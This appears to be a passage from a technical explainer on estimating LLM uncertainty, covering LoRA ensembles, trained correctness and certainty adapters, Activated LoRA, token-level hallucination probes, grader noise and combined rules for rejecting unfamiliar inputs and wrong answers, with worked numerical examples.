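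Wang and colleagues tested detection using the top probability of the averaged prediction as the score. In two of their settings, the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar datasets was around 0.5 or lower, with or without an ensemble. They suggest that a model may fail to detect unfamiliar questions because it can answer them.

Balabanov and Linander tested mutual information itself. They trained five rank-8 adapters for Mistral-7b on each of three datasets: CommonsenseQA, MMLU science and technology, and MMLU social sciences. When they trained on CommonsenseQA, total entropy and mutual information both tended to be higher on MMLU questions than on CommonsenseQA questions. The AUROCs were above 0.5 but well short of 1, so many MMLU questions were hard to distinguish from CommonsenseQA questions by either measure.

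When the adapters were trained on science and technology questions, both scores ranked the datasets backwards. The adapters disagreed more about held-out science questions than about social science or everyday questions, which were types of question they had not been trained on. Balabanov and Linander conclude that the science questions are hard for the model even after training, while it already knows enough to answer the others. The small training set probably made this worse.

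This is a failure of OOD detection, but an operator who accepts correct answers on any subject might not mind, as long as agreement between the adapters did indicate a correct answer.

The evidence on that condition is mixed. Balabanov and Linander plotted correct and incorrect answers separately for the adapters trained on CommonsenseQA. Many wrong answers to science questions had high total entropy and low mutual information, meaning that each adapter spread its probability over several options in a similar way. A detector using only mutual information would have missed those answers, while one using total entropy could have flagged them. On social science questions, longer training also lowered the entropy of some wrong answers, making them harder to catch with either measure.

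An operator who already runs several adapters can compute both scores without further passes. Total entropy is the safer choice for flagging wrong answers because it includes the uncertainty that the adapters share. Mutual information is more useful for deciding what to add to the training data, since it picks out the questions on which more examples should make the adapters agree. It is still unclear whether either score catches enough additional errors to justify five passes. Researchers would have to compare the AUROC for wrong answers with that of one adapter's top probability, which needs only one pass and was the strongest baseline in the image tests by Jaeger and colleagues.

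## Training an adapter to judge whether an answer is correct

If five adapters all choose the same wrong answer with high confidence, neither their averaged prediction nor their disagreement reveals the error. A developer with an answer key can instead collect answers that the model got right and wrong, and train a detector adapter to tell them apart. The adapter reads the question and the answer, then outputs the probability that the answer is correct. It can flag a wrong answer even to an ordinary exam question, and it needs one extra pass instead of five. But training it requires at least a thousand or so graded answers, and its scores depend on how accurate the grading is and which questions it covers.

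### The recipe

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained such adapters for six models: LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. Their method has five steps.

1. The model answers about 20,000 questions from 16 public datasets, which cover school science, common sense, mathematics and reading comprehension.
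2. A grader marks each answer right or wrong. For multiple-choice questions, a program compares the chosen letter with the key. For open-ended questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo compares the model's answer with the reference answer.
3. The developer trains a rank-8 LoRA adapter to predict the grade from the question and the answer.
4. During training, a penalty discourages the adapted model from drifting away from the original one.
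5. The developer rescales the resulting probabilities by temperature scaling, using 2,000 graded answers kept out of training.

In one version, the text after the answer asks whether the answer is correct and offers two options, "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The adapter's confidence comes from the model's logits z for these two options:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{no}}}+e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}$$

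Suppose the medical model has answered "ulnar nerve", and the logits are 2 for no and 1 for yes. The probability that the answer is correct is then 0.27. Because the answer is wrong, the training loss for this example is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training would lower the probability further. Dividing the logits by a rescaling constant of 2 gives 1 and 0.5, which raises the probability to 0.38.

With the drift penalty, the full loss is

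$$\mathcal L=-\log p_\theta(c\mid q,a)+\kappa\Big[\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,m)\Big],\qquad m=\tfrac12(p_0+p_\theta)$$

Here q is the question, a the answer, c the grade and κ the strength of the penalty. The term in brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original model's token probabilities, p₀, and the adapted model's, p_θ, measured on the answer tokens. It is zero if the two models agree and never exceeds log 2. Kapoor and colleagues label the penalty "KL" in their results, but they found ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence, in either direction, worked less well.

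Averaged over the six models, the penalty cut the ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, while the AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716. The penalty mostly corrected the adapter's confidence and hardly changed how it ranked the answers. Overfitting may explain the higher ECE without the penalty. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 32 examples, at least 16 passes through the data, so an adapter without the penalty could have memorised many of the grades and become overconfident.

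An AUROC of 0.716 is also modest. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, the adapter would catch about 20% of wrong answers while flagging 5% of right ones.

### Frozen features, LoRA and a yes/no question

Kapoor and colleagues compared three designs. The first is a probe, a small neural network that takes the frozen model's last-layer activations as input. The second adds LoRA to the model underneath the probe, so training can change those activations too. The third also trains a LoRA adapter but replaces the probe with the yes/no question described above.

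On multiple-choice MMLU questions, the probe alone beat methods that need no training. When Kapoor and colleagues removed the options and had the models write their own answers, the probe fell behind, and good results required both LoRA and the yes/no question.

Open-ended answers are harder to judge because a model can phrase the same answer in several ways. It might divide its probability among "radial nerve", "the radial nerve" and "nervus radialis", so a low probability for one phrase does not mean the model's confidence in the answer is low. In tests, perplexity generally did not predict whether an open-ended answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, the top probability predicted correctness well, and it did so better in better models. A correctness adapter is therefore less useful for the medical model, which only picks a letter, than for a model that writes its answers.

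Two alternatives that need no training each had a weakness on open-ended questions. Sampling ten answers and counting how many agreed with the main one gave good calibration but separated right answers from wrong ones very poorly. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage separated them better, but calibration stayed poor even after rescaling.

The training set can be fairly small. Kapoor and colleagues varied it from 200 to 20,000 graded answers and found that about 1,000 were enough to beat the simpler methods and almost as useful as 20,000. Adding more examples helped less after about 5,000.

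### Questions unlike the training questions

The training data contained almost no social science, yet the adapters did about as well on social science as on other MMLU subjects. They also worked across question formats, although transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions was harder than the reverse. Even so, a LoRA adapter used with the yes/no question and trained only on multiple-choice answers did better on open-ended answers than a probe trained on them. When Kapoor and colleagues tested questions with no known answer, the adapters assigned lower confidence to the models' replies than prompting did.

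Programming was a harder test because the training data contained no code. Kapoor and colleagues took 62 easy problems from a coding site, ran the models' solutions against test cases, and compared the adapters' judgments with those the same models gave when simply asked whether the solution was right.

| Model | Correct solutions | ECE, prompting | ECE, adapter | AUROC, prompting | AUROC, adapter |
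|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3.2% | 41.0% | 46.4% | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.4% | 70.2% | 21.4% | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 21.0% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 0.471 | 0.702 |

The adapters ranked the solutions much better for all three models, but calibration got worse for two of them. LLaMA-2-7B solved only two of the 62 problems, so its AUROC depends on where those two solutions ranked, and its ECE is more informative. With 3% of solutions correct, an ECE of 46% means an average confidence of about 50% in programs that nearly always fail. An operator could use these scores to decide which programs to check first, but could not treat them as probabilities.

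### What people do with the scores

Kapoor and colleagues also ran a user study with 181 people, about 20 for each version of the experiment. Each participant answered 60 multiple-choice MMLU questions with help from Mistral 7B Instruct, and most saw a confidence score beside the model's answer. Participants followed the model more often when a trained adapter gave its answer high confidence and less often when the confidence was low, but they did not adjust in this way when the scores were random.

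The scores had little effect on average accuracy, but they helped the participants who scored lowest. The set-up may understate the benefit, because participants learned after each question whether the model had been right and could judge its reliability without any score. Several made up their own cut-offs. One became very sceptical below 50%, while another automatically accepted most answers above 45%. People who use fixed cut-offs like these need scores that are calibrated as well as correctly ranked.

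### A task adapter and a judge on one model

Kapoor and colleagues did not first fine-tune their models for a particular task. In *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) trained two add-ons for the same frozen model, one to answer questions and one to judge the answers, a method they call ASPIRE. Each add-on is a soft prompt, a set of 50 trained vectors much like a trained prefix. The answering prompt comes before the question and the judging prompt after the answer. LoRA could be used for either, but they did not test it.

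Training starts with the task prompt, which is then frozen. The model next produces ten highly probable answers to each training question, and a program labels each as correct or wrong by its overlap with the reference answer. The judging prompt is trained on the reference answer plus up to ten wrong answers and up to two correct ones per question. A fine-tuned model may get most of its training questions right, so using only one answer per question could yield few errors to learn from.

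The final score combines the judge's opinion with the probability of the answer:

$$g=(1-\alpha)\log f_{\text{norm}}(a\mid q)+\alpha\log P(\text{correct}\mid q,a)$$

Here f_norm is the answer's probability, adjusted for length, and α is 0.25. An answer with an adjusted probability of 0.8 and a 30% chance of being correct, as estimated by the judge, scores −0.47. A second answer with an adjusted probability of 0.6 and an estimated 90% chance of being correct scores −0.41, so it ranks higher despite its lower adjusted probability.

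The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers from the language model OPT-2.7B. Semantic entropy is the strongest or nearly the strongest alternative in each column. It samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.746 | 0.816 | 0.765 |
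| Answer probability only (α = 0) | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.757 |
| Judge only (α = 1) | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.795 |
| Both (α = 0.25) | 0.803 | 0.844 | 0.826 |

The judge alone did worse than the plain answer probability on TriviaQA. CoQA and SQuAD supply a passage that contains the answer, so the judge can check the model's answer against it. TriviaQA supplies no passage, and a small model may not have learned enough trivia to detect its own errors. Combining the judge's score with the answer probability helped on all three datasets, so a developer with a correctness adapter should still use the probability.

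ASPIRE needed more data than the adapters that Kapoor and colleagues trained. With 1,000 training questions, its AUROC on CoQA was 0.670, below the 0.710 from semantic entropy on the model without add-ons. It reached 0.737 with 2,000 questions and 0.803 with 50,000. These results don't isolate the effect of the judge's training data, because Chen and colleagues also cut the data for the task prompt, which changed the answers. The largest model they trained had 2.7 billion weights.

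### Certainty adapters

IBM Research has released a set of LoRA adapters for its model Granite 3.2 8B Instruct. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes one that writes a certainty percentage after an answer. The developers trained this adapter in two stages.

In the first stage, Granite answers questions from about 20 datasets, including MedMCQA, and the developers grade the answers. They then ask the model whether each answer is correct and train a three-layer probe on the activations that produce its reply. After temperature scaling, the probe had an expected calibration error of 2% on test data. In the second stage, they round the probe's probabilities to ten values (5%, 15%, ..., 95%) and train a LoRA adapter to write the rounded value as text.

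An operator can read the adapter's percentage like any other output, without needing access to the model's activations, as a probe does. But the adapter is trained on the probe's scores instead of directly on the grades, so it also learns the probe's mistakes. These mistakes are a concern because frozen-feature probes were the weakest of the three designs on open-ended answers in the tests by Kapoor and colleagues.

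On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the adapter's average ECE was 6.4%, compared with 20% for the original model. Its highest ECE on any subject was 10%, compared with 60% for the original model. Danilevsky and colleagues report no AUROC for this adapter, so it is unclear how well the adapter separates right answers from wrong ones.

Rounding also makes ranking coarser. Answers with probabilities of 81% and 89% both become 85%, so a threshold can no longer separate them. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) avoids this with a rank-8 adapter that takes an average over the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.2, the average is 7.7, or 86% of the maximum. The design uses the model's existing output layer, which was crucial for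 applying the adapter to later versions of the model.

The IBM adapter can also give a score from the question alone, before the model answers. An operator could use this score to send difficult questions to a larger model without generating an answer first. But the score would be the same whether the model then chose the ulnar or the radial nerve, so it cannot detect which answer is wrong. An operator should also treat refusals separately. "I don't know" is not a correct answer to the question, so the adapter may give it a very low certainty even when it is the right response.

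### Activated LoRA and the cost of running a judge

Transformers store a key vector and a value vector for every token in each attention layer, in a key-value (KV) cache, to avoid recomputing them. An ordinary LoRA judge cannot reuse the cache from the model that wrote the answer, because LoRA changes the keys and values of every token. The judge has to process the whole conversation again, including any long documents, to write a short verdict.

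Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, solve this by leaving the adapter off until a short invocation sequence appears. For the certainty adapter, this is a four-token marker that opens a turn for a role named "certainty". If the adapter switches on at token s, the output of an adapted layer for token t is

$$h_t=\begin{cases}Wx_t, & t<s\\ Wx_t+BAx_t, & t\ge s\end{cases}$$

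Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so switching on the adapter at token s doesn't affect any token before s. The keys and values for those earlier tokens are the same as in the original model at every layer, so the adapter can reuse the existing cache and process only the marker and its own verdict.

Suppose the cache holds a conversation of 10,000 tokens. With ordinary LoRA, the model must process all 10,004 tokens and compare each with every earlier one, which takes about 50 million comparisons in each attention layer. With activated LoRA, it processes only the four new tokens and makes about 40,000 comparisons. Several judges can share the cache, so adding a second one takes little extra memory.

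The measured savings are smaller because both versions still write the verdict. Greenewald and colleagues timed seven models with up to 14 billion weights. The original model wrote 256 tokens and each judge wrote 16. With a 250-token prompt, activated LoRA made the judging step two to seven times faster. With the longest prompts, it made that step more than 20 times faster for most models and up to 35 times faster for one. The whole process sped up less, since writing the original answer takes the same time either way.

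ASPIRE can also reuse the earlier computation, because its judging prompt comes after the answer and leaves that computation unchanged, including the effect of the task prompt. In describing Activated LoRA, Greenewald and colleagues assume that the original model wrote the answer. If a task adapter wrote it, as with the medical model, the cache contains different keys and values from those the judge was trained on. The developer could merge the task adapter into the weights and train the judge on the merged model, but would then lose separate access to Ax.

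Activated LoRA is at a disadvantage in principle because it cannot change how the model represents the conversation. Ordinary LoRA can mark relevant information as the model processes the conversation, while activated LoRA can only change how later tokens retrieve it. Greenewald and colleagues found that activated LoRA sometimes needs a higher rank for this reason, though a rank of 32 was enough in their tests.

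On seven general tasks and four models, the median accuracy difference between ordinary LoRA and activated LoRA was zero, and the mean difference was 0.6 percentage points in favour of ordinary LoRA. Some individual differences were large, in both directions. On one task with Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary LoRA scored 86% and activated LoRA 35%, while on another the scores were 52% and 89%. Some test sets had fewer than 20 questions, so the results do not rule out a real loss of accuracy with activated LoRA on a particular task.

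The certainty adapter's average error was 0.49 steps with activated LoRA and 0.50 with ordinary LoRA, each about five percentage points. This error measures how closely each adapter matched the probe's output, not how well it predicted correctness.

A detector of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, lost some accuracy with activated LoRA. Its recall was 86.3%, compared with 89.8% for ordinary LoRA, and its false alarm rate was 1.3%, compared with 1.1%. Greenewald and colleagues call the difference very small, but the activated version missed about a third more jailbreaks. The reported accuracies imply that about half of the 3,282 test prompts were jailbreaks, so the activated version missed about 225 of them and the ordinary version about 167. That gap is too large to be sampling noise in the test set.

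### Flagging invented details word by word

A single probability is less useful for a long answer. A medical explanation may name the right nerve and then cite a clinical trial that never took place, and a reader needs to know which part to distrust. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors that score each token as the model writes it, to catch invented entities such as names, dates and citations.

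To get labels, they prompted models for long, detailed answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to find the entities in each answer and check them. The detector is a linear probe near the end of the model, with or without LoRA in the layers below it. In the loss, a span s is the group of tokens that make up one entity, p_i is the score of token i and y is 1 for an invented entity:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{probe}}=(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big)$$

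BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −log of the probability the detector gives the right label, and w_i gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of others. The loss includes the second term because often only part of an entity is wrong. Suppose Claude labels "published in 1987" as invented, but only the year is wrong, and the detector gives the three words scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The first term, ignoring the weights, is 4.0, because it penalizes the low scores on "published" and "in". The second is only 0.1, because one high score in the span is enough to keep it low. Training starts with ω at 0 and raises it to 1, so the second term gradually replaces the first.

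The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell shows the AUROC, then the recall at a 10% false alarm rate. The false alarm rate is measured over supported entities or, for mathematics, over correct solutions.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
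| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The detectors carried over well to the medical and mathematical prompts, which were not in the training data. Most of the gain on long answers came from training on labels, since even the linear probe far outperformed semantic entropy. LoRA added six or seven points of recall on these answers but lost four points on mathematics. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small nonlinear network that reads the frozen activations, which takes less compute than LoRA, and reports significantly better detection than with a linear probe.

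The LoRA probe runs while the model generates its answer, so it needs no second pass, but it changes what the model writes. The drift penalty therefore matters more here than for a judge that the operator switches on after the answer is written. With a strong penalty on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on long factual answers was 0.890, close to the 0.894 from the default training. The output probabilities hardly changed, and GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's in 53% of comparisons.

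Obeso and colleagues do not consider the detectors reliable enough for practical use. In one test, the system stopped and output "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above a threshold. Reducing false statements meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The method can also miss errors that involve only real entities, such as a real drug paired with the wrong disease.

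Other adapters check an answer against documents instead of general knowledge. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds documents for the model to answer from. The library from Danilevsky and colleagues includes a rank-8 adapter that scores how well the documents support each sentence of the answer. On the question-answering part of the RAGTruth benchmark, it caught 77% of unsupported answers with a precision of 68%. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted without further training, caught 91%, but its precision was only 33%.

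Another adapter in the library checks whether the documents contain an answer before Granite answers. It increased the share of unanswerable questions that Granite identified from 8% to 37%, but also increased the share of answerable questions wrongly treated as unanswerable from 3% to 12%.

### Judging another model's answers

Danilevsky and colleagues warn against using their certainty adapter on answers from any model except Granite, but two other results seem to contradict this. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B told LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones better than LLaMA-2 7B did. Obeso and colleagues trained a detector on each of five models' answers and tested it on answers from the other four. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on answers from the model the detector was trained on.

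The results are compatible because a detector can rank another model's answers well and still misestimate how likely they are to be correct. That model may be right much more or less often than the one the detector was trained on. Kapoor and colleagues also trained the judge on graded answers from the model it was judging, which Danilevsky and colleagues did not do.

Good results on another model's answers suggest that the detector does not depend on a signal available only inside the model that wrote them, although it may partly be learning which questions are hard. A developer could therefore use an open model to judge a closed model's answers, and a stronger judge should help. Detectors built on larger models did better in tests by Obeso and colleagues, though their adapters also had more weights. A separate judge cannot reuse the answering model's cache, so it has to process the whole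 conversation itself.

### Dependence on the grader

A correctness adapter learns to predict the grade an answer was given, and that grade may be wrong. Kapoor and colleagues compared automatic graders with their own judgement on open-ended answers from LLaMA-2 13B chat. The table shows how far each grader's estimate of the model's accuracy was from their own estimate, in percentage points. "Text match" counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer.

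| Subject | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 1.5 | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| World religions | 1.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Chemistry | 1.0 | 5.4 | 13.8 |
| Philosophy | 14.5 | 2.3 | 22.8 |
| Average | 4.5 | 8.7 | 16.8 |

They chose GPT-3.5 Turbo for its speed and cost, but on anatomy it was slightly worse than text matching. The real error rates may also be higher than these figures, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in the accuracy estimate. For example, a grader that wrongly accepts ten answers out of 100 and wrongly rejects ten others gets the overall accuracy right but mislabels 20 answers.

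Chen and colleagues grade answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common. The usual form of ROUGE-L gives "the radial nerve" a score of 0.8 against the reference "radial nerve". Chen and colleagues require more than 0.9 for a correct label in training but only 0.7 in testing, so this answer would count as wrong in training and correct in testing. The strict threshold keeps wrong answers out of the correct group, but it also trains the judge to reject some correct ones.

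Labels for invented entities are even noisier. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. If 200 of 1,000 entities were invented, the system would label about 161 of those and 126 real ones as invented, so 44% of its "invented" labels would be wrong. The same system labelled the test data, so some of the detector's apparent false alarms may be labelling errors.

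Random labelling errors mostly add noise, but consistent ones are more harmful. If a grader tends to accept long, confident answers, the adapter will learn to score them highly, and a test with the same grader will count those scores as correct. A developer can check for this by having people grade a few hundred test answers.

Newer work still depends on automatic graders. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) trains a rank-32 LoRA adapter to estimate how often a model succeeds with a given amount of evidence. The model answers each case ten times, which gives a success rate instead of a single right or wrong label. On the medical dataset MedQA, GPT-5.6 Luna grades each answer by whether a physician would accept it as the same diagnosis as the reference. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points if the true rate is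 70%.

### Dependence on the mix of questions

The share of correct answers in the training data also affects the scores. Suppose the model got 60% of the training questions right but gets only 20% right after deployment, and that right and wrong answers otherwise look the same to the adapter as before. Bayes' rule then gives the true odds that an answer is correct:

$$\text{true odds}=\text{adapter's odds}\times\frac{0.2/0.8}{0.6/0.4}=\frac{\text{adapter's odds}}{6}$$

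If the adapter gives an answer an 80% probability of being correct, its odds are 4 to 1, but the true odds are 4 to 6, which is a probability of 40%. The ranking of answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC. This could explain much of the pattern in the programming test, where the models were right far less often and two of the adapters ranked the solutions better but were badly overconfident.

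Temperature scaling cannot correct this error, even with new data, because it never moves a probability from above 50% to below 50%. The operator would also have to add a constant to the logits, and would need graded answers from the new source to choose that constant.

The length of the training answers also matters. Obeso and colleagues found that linear probes trained on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Adding more short examples did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. Short answers are much easier to label, but they are a poor substitute for long ones if the deployed model writes paragraphs.

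Tests on a new dataset can still rely on graded answers from that dataset. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) describes LoRA adapters trained on 5,000 MMLU examples and tested, without further training, on 684 questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. But the researchers chose the settings for each test using graded answers to the other nine-tenths of the TruthfulQA questions. An operator facing a new kind of question would not have those graded answers.

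For the medical model, the safest training data would be its own answers to medical questions it did not see during fine-tuning. The model would probably be right more often on questions it was fine-tuned on, so an adapter trained on its answers to those questions would be overconfident on new ones.

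## Catching unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers together

A correctness adapter can flag the wrong answer to the nerve question, and a distance score can flag the law question. An operator who wants to catch both could run two detectors, add their scores, or train a single model for both tasks. The last is the hardest, because teaching a model to recognise unfamiliar inputs tends to make its confidence a worse predictor of its errors.

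### Adding distance to entropy

In a second experiment, Salimbeni and colleagues tested how well their scores separate the medical model's wrong answers from its right ones. The table gives AUROCs on MedMCQA exam questions and on the near-OOD and far-OOD subjects from MMLU.

| Score | MedMCQA | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answer | 0.554 | 0.541 | 0.547 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.528 | 0.509 | 0.510 |
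| Mahalanobis, last layer, plus entropy | 0.582 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Mahalanobis, LoRA | 0.531 | 0.523 | 0.509 |
| Mahalanobis, LoRA, plus entropy | 0.589 | 0.576 | 0.543 |

Mahalanobis distance on LoRA embeddings detected law questions as OOD with an AUROC of 0.994. On the far-OOD subjects, which include law, its AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.509, close to chance. Nearly all of these questions lie far from the training data, but the model still answers some correctly.

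Adding entropy helps on exam questions and near-OOD subjects, but on far-OOD subjects the sum does no better than entropy alone (AUROC 0.543 against 0.547). Even the best AUROC in the table, 0.589, is low. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, it would mean catching about 9% of wrong answers at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 7% for entropy alone. The gain from using LoRA embeddings instead of last-layer activations is small enough to be due to chance (0.589 against 0.582 on exam questions).

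The formula for the sum contains an apparent mistake. Entropy has an upper limit and distance does not, so Salimbeni and colleagues first convert the distance to a p-value. If the training embeddings follow a Gaussian, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the embedding has dimensions. The p-value is the share of familiar inputs that would lie at least as far out. Their appendix gives

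$$p(x)=1-F_d\big(\mathrm{MD}^2(x)\big),\qquad \text{score}(x)=H(x)+p(x)$$

where F_d is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom and H is the entropy of the answer. A distant input has a p-value near zero, so this score falls as inputs become stranger. Suppose the entropy is 0.3 for both a law question with a p-value of 0 and a typical exam question with a p-value of 0.5. The scores are 0.3 and 0.8, so a detector would flag the exam question first. With 1 − p in place of p, they are 1.3 and 0.8, and the detector would flag the law question first.

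The appendix seems to contain two write-up errors. First, it leaves out 1 − p, which Salimbeni and colleagues probably used instead of p. In their table, wrong answers are slightly more common at greater distances, so adding p should have made entropy a worse detector, not a better one. Second, the appendix squares a distance that is already squared in its definition, which, taken literally, would give practically every question a p-value of zero.

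The conversion may also explain why distance adds nothing on far-OOD subjects. With 1,024 dimensions, squared distances of 1,300 and 2,000 for two law questions are both so far above the average for familiar inputs that 1 − p exceeds 0.999 for each. Distance then adds the same amount to both scores, so their ranking depends only on entropy.

### The best rule for each task

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, compare the best possible rules for the two tasks. For catching errors, the best rule accepts an input if

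$$\max_y P(y\mid x)\ \ge\ 1-c$$

where c is the cost of rejecting an input, relative to a cost of 1 for accepting a wrong answer. If c is 0.2, the rule accepts answers that are at least 80% likely to be correct. For OOD detection, the best rule accepts an input if

$$\frac{p(x\mid \text{in})}{p(x\mid \text{out})}\ >\ \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where π is the share of inputs that are familiar. If 90% are familiar, the rule rejects an input only when it is at least nine times as probable under the unfamiliar source as under the familiar one.

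The second rule does not use the answer. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a classifier's epistemic uncertainty disappears as its training data grow, while the density ratio does not.

Suppose a classifier separates two equally common classes whose inputs cluster around −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Inputs near 0 could belong to either class, so confidence is low and errors are common there. Unfamiliar inputs near 0 also get low confidence, which is why plain confidence can be a good baseline for catching both unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers. But confidence is even higher at 6 than at 2, although familiar inputs are about 3,000 times rarer at 6, so it would miss an unfamiliar input there.

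Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for doing both tasks at once. It rejects an input if

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\big(1-\max_y P(y\mid x)\big)+c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p(x\mid \text{out})}{p(x\mid \text{in})}\ >\ c_{\text{in}}$$

Here c_in is the penalty for rejecting a familiar input, c_out is the penalty for accepting an unfamiliar one, and the remainder is the penalty for accepting a wrong answer to a familiar input. The constants also reflect how common unfamiliar inputs are. Setting c_out to zero gives the rule for errors, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to zero gives the rule for OOD inputs.

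The table applies the rule to invented values, with c_in and c_out both set to 0.2. The score is 0.6 times the doubt about the answer plus 0.2 times the density ratio, and the rule rejects any input that scores above 0.2.

| Question | Top probability | Density ratio, out/in | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear exam question | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 | accept |
| Badly worded exam question | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.31 | reject |
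| Nutrition question | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 | reject |
| Law question | 0.95 | 5.00 | 1.03 | reject |
| Nerve question, confident wrong answer | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.07 | accept |

Neither term is large enough on its own to reject the nutrition question, but their sum is. The rule is optimal only with the true probabilities, and a real model can assign 90% probability to the ulnar nerve, as in the last row. A correctness adapter could give a better estimate of the first term.

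The sum of entropy and 1 − p has a similar form to the optimal rule, but 1 − p never exceeds 1, whereas the density ratio has no upper limit. The optimal rule therefore rejects a strange enough input however confident the model is. With entropy plus 1 − p, a law question that the model answers confidently could score 1.1 (entropy 0.1, 1 − p = 1), which is lower than the 1.4 of an ordinary exam question (entropy 0.9, 1 − p = 0.5). The likelihood ratio from switching the adapter on and off estimates the density ratio more directly, but its raw values are too extreme to add to a probability without rescaling.

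Narasimhan and colleagues tested their sum on image classifiers, using existing scores in place of the unknown true values. They measured the average penalty for accepted mistakes across rejection rates, where lower is better. With photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, confidence alone scored 0.318 and the sum scored 0.204. With textures, the sum scored 0.461, worse than the 0.350 from confidence alone. Replacing its OOD score with a different one lowered this to 0.241. Adding a poor OOD score can therefore give worse results than using confidence alone, and an operator may not know in advance which score suits the inputs that will arrive.

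*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) argues for keeping the two scores separate. An operator can always build an optimal rule from the pair for any weighting of the different mistakes, while a single combined score fixes the weighting in advance. Separate scores also show why an input was flagged. A hospital could then refuse a law question but send a doubtful exam answer to a doctor.

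### How training on outliers affects confidence

The usual way to train a classifier for OOD detection is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018. The developer adds a set of unrelated inputs to the training data and trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all the classes on those inputs. At test time, low confidence signals an unfamiliar input.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) derives what an ideal classifier would learn from this kind of training. With suitable weighting, its prediction is a blend of the true class probabilities and an even spread over the K classes:

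$$f(y\mid x)=w(x)\,P(y\mid x)+\frac{1-w(x)}{K}$$

Here w(x) is the probability that x is familiar. Suppose there are four classes, and two familiar inputs have top probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55. If both resemble the outliers enough that w(x) is 0.5, their confidences fall to 0.60 and 0.40, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.20.

The ranking gets worse because w differs between inputs; shrinking every gap equally would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. If the first input has an unusual form and a w of 0.3, its confidence falls to 0.46. If the second looks ordinary and has a w of 0.9, its confidence is 0.52. The first answer now has the lower confidence, even though it is more likely to be right.

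Zhu and colleagues found such damage in image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, outlier exposure worsened the AURC for detecting errors from 89 to 103 thousandths. About half of the increase came from lower accuracy and half from a worse ranking of the classifier's answers. With the classifier unchanged, replacing the top probability with the energy score, an OOD score computed from all the model's logits, gave an AURC of 129 thousandths. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, outlier exposure did much less harm, raising the AURC from 9.5 to 10.1 thousandths.

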